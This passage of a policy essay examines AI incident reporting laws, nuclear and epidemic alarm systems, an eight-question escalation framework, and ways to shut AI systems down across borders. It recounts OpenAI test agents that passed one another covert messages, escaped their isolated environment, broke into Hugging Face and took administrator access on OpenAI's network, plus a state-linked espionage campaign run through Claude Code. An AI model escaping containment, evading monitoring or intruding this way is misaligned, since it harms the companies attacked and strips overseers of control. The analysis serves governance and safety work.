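Developers have good reasons not to report. A report can lead to an investigation, lawsuits and lost customers, while most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. The fines for not reporting are small by comparison. In New York, a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is therefore less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine for a first violation would be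 no more than $100,000, which may be less than its lawyers would charge to prepare the report.

Outside investigators can't easily correct for this, because they depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked. California lets the public report incidents, and its law also provides for reports from employees. Employees are the more promising source, since few outsiders would know what had happened.

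Companies sometimes disclose failures voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. OpenAI has complained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, citing Reuters. This is a good argument for legally requiring every developer to report, so that a company that discloses its failures no longer looks worse than rivals that would otherwise stay silent.

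### Compulsory reports that stay confidential

Industry groups objected to the state laws before they passed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told reporters that California's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' burdens without improving safety enough, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, given the dispute over deception. The complaint about burden is less convincing, because the rules are so narrow that they did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

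Developers have three more specific worries, and legislators have answered each of them to some extent.

Liability is the most obvious deterrent to reporting, because a plaintiff could use a report as evidence. Provisions in the EU's Code and New York law address this risk, but neither gives immunity. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York lets large developers argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, which *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes as an attempt to lessen the impact of liability.

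Companies also worry about trade secrets. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. In California, developers and members of the public file these reports through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

Security is the most serious concern. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help somebody repeat the attack, and a government database of such accounts would be an obvious target for spies. California's officials must "strongly consider" these risks before passing on a report. But this caution can delay a warning to another developer whose systems have the same flaw.

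A report can be both compulsory and confidential, as US state laws already show. A purely voluntary scheme, like the one for pilots, brings in reports of near misses that no law could list in advance. It works badly for thefts of model weights, because the company with the most to hide can choose not to take part. It would be sensible to require reports of a few grave events by law, whether or not they have caused harm, and to provide a voluntary, confidential channel for everything else. The compulsory list might include stolen weights, unauthorised entry into outside systems and evading monitoring.

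Confidentiality also delays warnings to other developers. From January 2027, California will publish an annual summary with anonymous, aggregated information. It may inform legislators, but it will come too late for a developer that needs to fix a flaw within days. Neither state law requires regulators to separate the technical warning from the rest of the report, but doing so could avoid the delay. Other developers would learn within days which flaw to look for, while the company's name and the details of the attack stayed secret.

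### Proposals for a federal duty

No US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents of this kind. Members of Congress have proposed reporting requirements, including in an AI Incident Reporting Act, but none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. The federal government has also opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. An executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

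Under both state laws, officials may let developers comply with a future federal rule instead of the state's own reporting duty if the federal rule is at least as strict. California would not require a copy of the federal report, but New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires developers to send the state a copy at the same time as they file with the federal government.

A federal reporting duty would give foreign governments one office to call instead of several state offices with different deadlines. It would also cover developers in every state. But if Congress copied the states' definition of a reportable incident, a developer whose model weights were stolen would still not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

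## Deciding when an incident needs an international response

Most incidents that developers report to a national authority will not concern other countries. Officials have to identify the few that do, often before anyone knows the cause. Governments already make similar decisions through two alarm systems, one for nuclear accidents and one for epidemics.

### The alarm for nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later a radiation alarm went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish officials asked about it.

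Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted two treaties at the IAEA. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, took effect on 27 October 1986 and has 136 parties, by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's count. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state responsible must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause and the release. It may report an assumed cause, so it can't delay notification until its engineers have finished investigating.

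Under the second treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state can ask other governments or the IAEA for experts and equipment. They must answer promptly but may refuse, and the state that asked stays in charge of the work on its own territory.

The duty to notify depends on whether the release could cross a border, however severe the accident is at home. Severity is rated separately on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale of 1990, which runs from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident). *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) points out that the scale is meant to inform the public and triggers no legal duty. That is sensible because early ratings can be too low. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 and raised it to level 7 only a month later,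 so a duty that began at level 5 or above would have started days late.

### The alarm for epidemics

The International Health Regulations are rules on disease outbreaks that bind 197 parties. States rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, to cover any event that could spread disease across borders. Each party keeps a national office that WHO can reach at any hour. When the office hears of an outbreak, it works through a flow chart in Annex 2, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*.

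A single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For anything else, including illness of unknown cause, officials answer the four questions that WHO's *Reporting events* lists:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

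If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. Eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers meet that condition, so the instrument is weighted towards notification. Officials don't need to know what caused the outbreak or to show that it has already spread.

WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that the 24-hour limit starts only once the state has assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays notification. WHO expects states to finish the assessment within 48 hours, but the article on notification sets no such limit. A compilation of proposed amendments by WHO (2023) shows that the United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia all wanted to add one, but the final text left it out. New York's 72-hour limit for AI developers can't be delayed in this way.

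Approval also takes time. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the national office to get the health department's approval even for a confirmed case of a disease on the always-notify list. If officials strongly suspect such a disease but have no laboratory confirmation, they "may discuss" it with WHO.

When a state notifies WHO of a possible emergency, WHO generally keeps the information from other states until it confirms international spread, declares an emergency or finds that the country cannot contain the outbreak. WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected state and an emergency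 committee of outside experts. If the state disagrees, the Director-General can declare the emergency after 48 hours with the committee's advice.

The committee only advises. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members opposed it. The recommendations that follow a declaration do not bind states either.

### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

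| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known cases | December 2013, Guinea | December 2019, Wuhan |
| WHO learned of the outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
| WHO declared an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Delay between the two | 138 days | 30 days |
| Reported cases at the declaration | About 1,700 | About 7,800 |

Guinea's clinics took three months to recognise Ebola, which nobody had seen there before. The government then notified WHO promptly, but WHO took another four and a half months to declare an emergency. In June 2014, Médecins Sans Frontières, whose doctors were treating many of the patients, said the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials worried that month that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The epidemic killed more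 than 11,000 people. The encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations* summarises seven major reviews, which named poor compliance with the regulations as a major reason for the slow response.

WHO learned of COVID-19 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and got a reply on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require one within 24 hours. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, so WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited another week before declaring one.

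Many governments did little after the declaration, which did not oblige them to do anything in particular. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode for WHO's members, called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only after 11 March, six weeks after the declaration, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the regulations.

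### What the 2024 amendments changed

In response to the pandemic, WHO's members proposed more than 300 changes to the International Health Regulations and adopted a much shorter set in June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. They also require each state to name an authority to carry out the regulations at home, and create a committee of states to discuss how well the regulations are being carried out, without the power to penalise anyone.

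States rejected proposals for a lower level, including one that would have let WHO issue an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency but still called for advice. The Director-General's formal choice at the start of an outbreak is still only whether to declare an emergency, which makes hesitation like that of June 2014 more likely.

Eleven states had rejected the amendments by November 2025: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they first needed parliamentary approval and could withdraw their rejections later. The other four seem to object on grounds of sovereignty. The American rejection is the most striking, because the United States had started the process with its own proposed amendments in January 2022. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes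 to global health rules* reports that Washington sent its formal rejection on 18 July 2025. Tedros replied that the rejection rested on "inaccuracies" and noted that the United States had helped negotiate the text, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*.

This shows that an AI regime could lose a government's support after an election. An alarm system can survive such a loss, since the 2005 notification rules still apply to states that rejected the changes.

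### Eight questions for an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of Annex 2, but Gomez and colleagues, a team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce working with The Future Society, have designed one. They started with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI law and from the alarm systems of other fields, and kept eight. An assessor works through these in order for each incident and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response. "Alert" means sending other countries information or offering help. "Discard" means no international action is needed, though the country concerned may still investigate.

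1. **Was AI a causal factor?** If it clearly was not, discard. If nobody is sure, keep the incident and look for evidence.
2. **Is the system in scope?** A legal regime might exclude military systems, for example. The team proposes no exclusions.
3. **Does an immediate trigger apply?** Escalate if a model has given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer has no confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down.
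4. **Is it part of a pattern?** If a related incident occurred recently, add the harms together and assess them as one. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar type of use and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Is there serious harm?** Check whether the harm falls into one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or damage to privacy, and rate it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Escalate at 4 or 5.
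6. **Does it cross borders?** Escalate if harm has occurred in two or more countries. If harm is still spreading across borders, escalate when stopping it needs action abroad or when the harm is irreversible; otherwise, alert.
7. **Does permanent damage in one country affect others?** If so, escalate, even if the incident is over.
8. **Was it a near miss?** Alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could occur in other developers' systems or other countries. Otherwise, discard.

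Gate 3 works like WHO's list of diseases, and gate 6 is based on the same reasoning as the nuclear convention. The port attack by the shipping company's booking agent might never get past gate 1, because the port's officials had no reason to think AI was involved. If it did, it would probably reach gate 6, because the developer who could stop it was abroad.

### The test on ten incidents

The team then took ten real incidents through the gates, along with variants in which they changed a detail.

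| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked cyber-espionage using Claude (2025) | Escalate | 5 |
| Mass sexual deepfakes made with Grok (2026) | Escalate | 6 |
| Psychological harm from chatbots (2025 onwards) | Escalate | 6 |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence (2024–2026) | Escalate | 5 |
| Poisoning of AI training data by a linked network (2024 onwards) | Escalate | 5 |
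| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (2026) | Alert | 8 |
| Agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its code (2026) | Alert | 8 |
| Alleged ricin plot in India (2025) | Discard | 1 |
| Canadian school shooting by a ChatGPT user (2026) | Discard | 1 |
| Israeli military targeting systems (2024) | Discard | 2 |

In the espionage case, a group linked to the Chinese state built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it against critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent did most of the work of finding weaknesses, writing attack code and extracting data, while people approved the main steps. AI was plainly a cause, so the incident passes gate 1, and no exclusion applies at gate 2. None of the immediate triggers at gate 3 applies, because the attack involved no CBRN weapon or stolen weights, and Anthropic kept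 control of its model and shut the campaign down. The team found no earlier related incident at gate 4, and at gate 5 they rated the damage to infrastructure and privacy at 4, which is enough to escalate.

That rating is based almost entirely on Anthropic's own account. The company developed the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings, and outside researchers could not check the main claims.

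The Grok case took a different route through the gates. In January 2026 thousands of people used the image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent, and posted them on X. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. The incident passed gates 1 and 2, and no immediate trigger applied. At gate 4 the team combined the images into a single case, because they came from the same behaviour and the same kind of use. The combined harm scored only 3 at gate 5, so severity alone would not have justified escalation. Gate 6 justified it because regulators in at least twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. Gate 7 also supported escalation, because nobody can recall the images.

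Mass-produced sexual images of children score 3 on the severity scale, which suggests that the scale is flawed. Its upper levels depend on tangible results such as deaths and financial losses, and assessors cannot raise the score to reflect that the victims are children. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity test is "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm, and they want it to give more weight to victims' vulnerability.

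The test helps find such flaws, but it is weak evidence that the framework works. Ten incidents is a small sample, and two of them overlap because the data poisoning was part of the Russian influence campaign. The people who designed the gates also scored the incidents, after the events and without a deadline. There is no independent list of correct answers to compare the results with.

The scores also depend heavily on judgement. The team rates the Grok images at level 3 in the paper's results but at 4 to 5 in its discussion. The written rule at gate 2 excludes no domain, yet the team discarded the Israeli targeting systems because they were military. They estimate that that case was the gravest of the ten incidents, and suggest referring such cases to another body instead of dropping them. If the team applies its own rules inconsistently, officials in thirty countries will too. The team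 proposes exercises in which governments and developers work through the same cases, which would at least show where they disagree.

The attack on Hugging Face, which came after the test, would have been a hard case for gate 3. OpenAI could shut down the machines its agents ran on, but for days it did not know that its agents were the attackers, so it is unclear whether it lacked a "confirmed ability" to intervene. A clearer criterion would be whether anyone has confirmed that the system has stopped.

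### Four faults in current rules

Gomez and colleagues compared their gates with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and identified four faults.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm, as the rules on stolen weights do. The team would escalate without confirmed harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further and would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, explaining why the system is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. This would catch failures that nobody had thought to list. But it would also encourage developers to write vague documents,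 because making fewer specific claims would leave them with fewer incidents to report.

The second fault is judging each incident alone. EU rules instead require banks and other financial firms to report several minor computer failures as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent cause and together cross the threshold for a major incident. Related AI failures may occur at different companies, so only a body that receives reports from all of them could see the pattern. Time windows like this can also be too short. Analysts connected the parts of the Russian campaign months or years afterwards, using intelligence and journalism, and three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems.

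The third fault is the use of legal terms that nobody can test under pressure. An engineer reading logs during an incident can't decide whether it infringes EU laws on fundamental rights. The team wants regulators and developers to agree in advance on measurable substitutes, such as the number of affected accounts.

Finally, the rules assume that an incident is an event with a beginning and an end, which does not fit a standing condition.

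### Harms that never stop

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for patterns that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in one in 50 to 70. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Such conversations take place every week in many countries, though these figures do not show that the chatbots caused the users' problems.

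At gate 6, such a harm always qualifies for escalation. If officials respond every week, they will soon stop paying attention because they learn nothing new from the alarm. If they switch it off, they will miss a sudden deterioration. WHO has had a version of this problem with polio, which it declared an international emergency in May 2014. It was still renewing the declaration more than eleven years later, by which time people could no longer take "emergency" to mean that something had changed.

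Gomez and colleagues recommend tolerance-based monitoring, which banks use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every week and raises the alarm when losses go well above the usual range. For AI, this would take three steps, in order:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's "signs of psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment" overlap, but nobody can add them together.
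2. Developers measure each category continuously. What they have published so far are one-off studies.
3. Regulators decide how large a rise, over what period, counts as an incident.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of a million users each week and normally finds 700 in crisis. Chance alone will typically move that number by about 26 (the square root of 700). An alarm set at 780, roughly three times that distance above normal, will go off by chance about once in 14 years, and it will soon catch a lasting rise of a little over a tenth. With a sample of 10,000 users, the normal number would be 7, and the rate would have to double to give the same confidence. But if ten developers each tracked 50 harms this way, the 500 series would together produce about 35 false alarms a year.

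If analysts recalculate the baseline every year, a harm that grows by 10 percent annually will double in about seven years without ever exceeding the tolerance. The usual rate may also be unacceptable to begin with. Regulators would therefore need to set a fixed ceiling as well as a limit on change, because without a ceiling each developer in effect decides for itself how many users in crisis are normal.

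### False alarms and late ones

A false alarm wastes money and damages trust. WHO declared its first international emergency in April 2009, over a new strain of influenza. Governments bought large stocks of vaccine, the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating. Some observers think this criticism made WHO hesitate over Ebola five years later.

The AI framework would produce many false alarms as written. Suppose a shopping assistant overcharges one customer in France and another in Belgium by ten euros. AI caused the loss, financial loss is a recognised category, and the severity is minor. Yet gate 6 would trigger an international response because the harm occurred in two countries. Almost any fault in a popular product would qualify. Requiring a severity of at least level 3 at that gate would prevent most of these false alarms and would still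 have caught the Grok images.

Late alarms are the greater danger for fast incidents. Under the health regulations, a state that meets every deadline can take 48 hours to assess an event and 24 to notify WHO, and then disagree with the Director-General for another 48. Five days can therefore pass before the emergency committee considers whether to declare an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face was over in a weekend. An AI protocol can use Annex 2's questions but needs a faster timetable, at least for the triggers at gate 3. For those, the national office would have to call its counterparts before seeking its minister's approval.

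Officials will accept false alarms more readily if the first step is a telephone call, which wastes only an hour, rather than a summit, which embarrasses everyone who attended. The strongest argument for the framework's "alert" outcome is that it gives officials something to do while they are still unsure. WHO's members rejected a similar level for epidemics, so governments may also resist one for AI, but an alert would not oblige them to do anything.

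Officials also do not yet have the information they need to apply the gates. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) stresses that a trigger is workable only if the person applying it can get the relevant data in time. Today the most automated public database of AI incidents takes one to four days to process a news story. Gate 6 also depends on whether the affected country can cope alone, which nobody can judge during a crisis without preparation. Parties to the health regulations report on 15 of their own capacities every year, but AI has no equivalent self-assessment. Reviews of the Ebola response found that such self-assessment is inadequate without outside checks.

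### What reporting costs a state

In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and the government promptly told WHO. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its ability to detect variants quickly.

The regulations are supposed to prevent this. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026), states may not restrict traffic more than their chosen level of protection requires, and must tell WHO within 48 hours about measures that significantly interfere with it. But there is no penalty for breaking these rules, and a frightened government will close its border anyway. The next country to find a variant may hesitate to report it because of what happened to South Africa.

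The incentives to report look worse for AI. The state with the most to report is usually the one where the developer is based, which today mostly means the United States or China. Reporting would invite other countries to ban one of its most valuable products and reveal a weakness to its main rival. Concealment is also easier, because a stolen model sets off no alarms abroad. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, so the Soviet Union could hide the accident for only two days.

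WHO holds back a state's report until there is a reason to share it. Similar confidentiality would help with AI incidents, except for urgent technical warnings. Governments could also promise not to ban a model merely because its home country reported a fault, though South Africa's experience suggests they would not always keep the promise.

It would be safer to accept reports from other sources as well as the home state. Under the health regulations, WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and a state that finds an imported case is supposed to report it within 24 hours. WHO then asks the country where the outbreak seems to have begun for information, and that country has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. In an AI version, a government whose port or hospital was attacked could send its evidence to the country where it suspected the model was hosted, which would have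 a day to answer. Answering a specific question is politically much easier than admitting to an incident unprompted, and the other side could draw conclusions from a failure to answer. This would not require a central authority. The United States and China could use their new incident channel for such requests once they agree on what counts as an incident.

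## Stopping an AI system across borders

Once governments decide that an incident needs an international response, a company usually has to stop or contain the system, and that company is often in another country. In the shipping example, the government of country D, whose port was at a standstill, depended on companies in countries A and C.

### From a warning to seized hardware

The times below are rough estimates for companies and authorities that are prepared and willing to act.

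| Action | Who can take it | How fast | What it breaks | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other developers | The developer or the victim | Minutes, with a known contact | Nothing directly, though details may help attackers | No, only corrected |
| Restrict a user or function | The developer, or the business running the agent | Minutes | That customer's service, or every service using the function | Yes |
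| Revoke the agent's passwords and keys | Whoever issued them | Minutes each, but days to find them all | Other software using the same keys | Yes, by issuing new ones |
| Roll back to an earlier model | The developer | Hours to a day | Software adapted to the newer model | Yes |
| Shut the model down | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours for a product, days for every internal copy | Every service without a backup | Yes, if the weights survive |
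| Cut off cloud computing | The cloud provider | Hours | Everything else the customer runs there | Mostly, but unsaved work is lost |
| Seize hardware | Police where the machines are | Days to months | Services of everyone sharing the machines | Slowly |

How quickly an intervention can happen depends mostly on knowing its target. A developer can block an account in minutes if someone has identified it. Otherwise, the developer may have to switch off a function, such as running code, for everyone.

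Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a fault introduced by an update, but not one that the earlier version also has. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and safely restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

The US government has already caused a worldwide shutdown. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models kept running. The order came three days after the two models launched (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), so few businesses can have depended on them. An order against a model that thousands of companies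 had built into their software would do far more damage.

Those companies may not control the AI inside software they bought. TechTarget reports that some now ask vendors to include something like a kill switch in their contracts. The companies also need a tested fallback, such as an older model or a manual procedure. Recovery can take much longer than the original mistake. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

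A customer who loses one cloud provider can move to another. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit had already moved its data elsewhere, according to the newspaper.

Seizing hardware in several countries takes a long time to prepare. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over hundreds of servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. Each force acted under its own country's law, so the operation needed no international authority. But preparation took about two years, and Emotet was back within ten months.

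### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these 198 tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. They found ways to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. According to Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

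OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. After an outage, the company took the affected service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. When it resumed the tests on 7 July, it had closed the routes the agents were known to use but was still running a model that was good at finding others. Within a day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

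The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know which model the system used.

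Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still running and had turned to the company's own network, where they gained administrator access to a group of research computers on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day in response to an alert. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and they called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of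 an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

Shutting down the research model and related models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Although OpenAI was willing to act and had full control of its own machines, it took ten days from the first alert on 19 July to stop every copy. A government that orders a shutdown "within hours" should expect some copies to keep running unless the developer has a register of where they all are.

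OpenAI has since told staff who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI improved it with knowledge of this one.

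### The same event under a shared protocol

Suppose developers, large platforms and national authorities had agreed on four rules before the summer. If a system leaves its permitted environment, its developer pauses it until somebody has explained how it got out. Every participant has a contact on duty day and night. A victim of an unidentified agent can send technical evidence to all the developers, who must search their systems and reply within 24 hours. Each developer keeps a register of every running copy of its models.

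| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the protocol would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff let the test continue | A pause, which might have prevented the attack |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing its source | A request to all developers, and probably a match within a day or two |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access at OpenAI | Nothing to escalate, if OpenAI had already stopped the tests |
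| 23–29 July | OpenAI stopped the remaining copies in stages | A faster shutdown, using the register |

The rule on pausing offers the largest benefit, and OpenAI could have adopted it without anyone else's agreement. However, it would have worked only if staff recognised what they saw. The rule on sharing evidence would have saved up to about five days, but only after the intrusion was over. It would have limited the damage at OpenAI but would not have protected Hugging Face.

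A protocol could also have approved investigators in advance for access to hosted models that would not refuse to help them. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access only afterwards. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added to its original disclosure that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack. A protocol could have set a deadline for telling the owners of those services, so that they were warned earlier.

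This was otherwise an easy case. Both companies are American and both wanted the attack to stop, so nobody needed a foreign government's help or had to overcome a refusal.

### Emergency teams without the power to command

People who defend computers have needed fast help from strangers since November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected roughly a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Experts soon worked out how to stop it, but many administrators had disconnected from the network and so could not receive the instructions. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the first computer emergency response team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University.

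A CERT collects reports of attacks, investigates them and tells people how to protect themselves. Most countries now have a national team, and many large companies have their own. In 1990, after another worm exposed poor communication between the early teams, several of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It now has more than 700 members in over 100 countries. Existing members must vouch for new ones, so an analyst in Brazil who gets a warning from Japan has some reason to trust it.

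The teams mark sensitive messages with a shared set of labels, the Traffic Light Protocol. Only the individual recipients may see a red message. Recipients may pass an amber message to people in their own organisation and its clients who need it, and a green one to the wider security community. Anyone may see a message marked clear. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them will soon stop receiving warnings. Hugging Face could have marked its evidence amber and sent it to OpenAI without publishing it.

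CERTs also coordinate the disclosure of flaws. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. The team at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes after 45 days even if the maker has not repaired the flaw, which discourages delay. OpenAI privately disclosed flaws to JFrog, the maker of the software its agents had exploited. The same practice would work for a jailbreak that affects several companies' models, though retraining a model can take longer than patching a program.

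FIRST cannot order anyone to disconnect a machine, so rival states can join without giving up any authority. But politics still affects the forum's membership. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI network could lose members in the same way during a crisis, when their help would be most valuable.

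Parts of such a network exist. Carnegie Mellon set up a response team for AI security in 2023. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but all the companies that signed were American. Extending the network to Chinese developers would probably be easier through CERTs, which already have international contacts, than through a new organisation.

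*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among possible security measures, and response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors sell security services that the recommendations would favour, but a contact list and a playbook cost little.

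### Plans for an AI emergency

The most detailed proposal for compulsory shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July. In late November it was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

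The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if their operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The operator would have to be able to suspend individual accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. In drafting the rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a system or moving services to an earlier version.

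After a serious incident, the department could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court.

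Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, which would ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million. But a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for some time.

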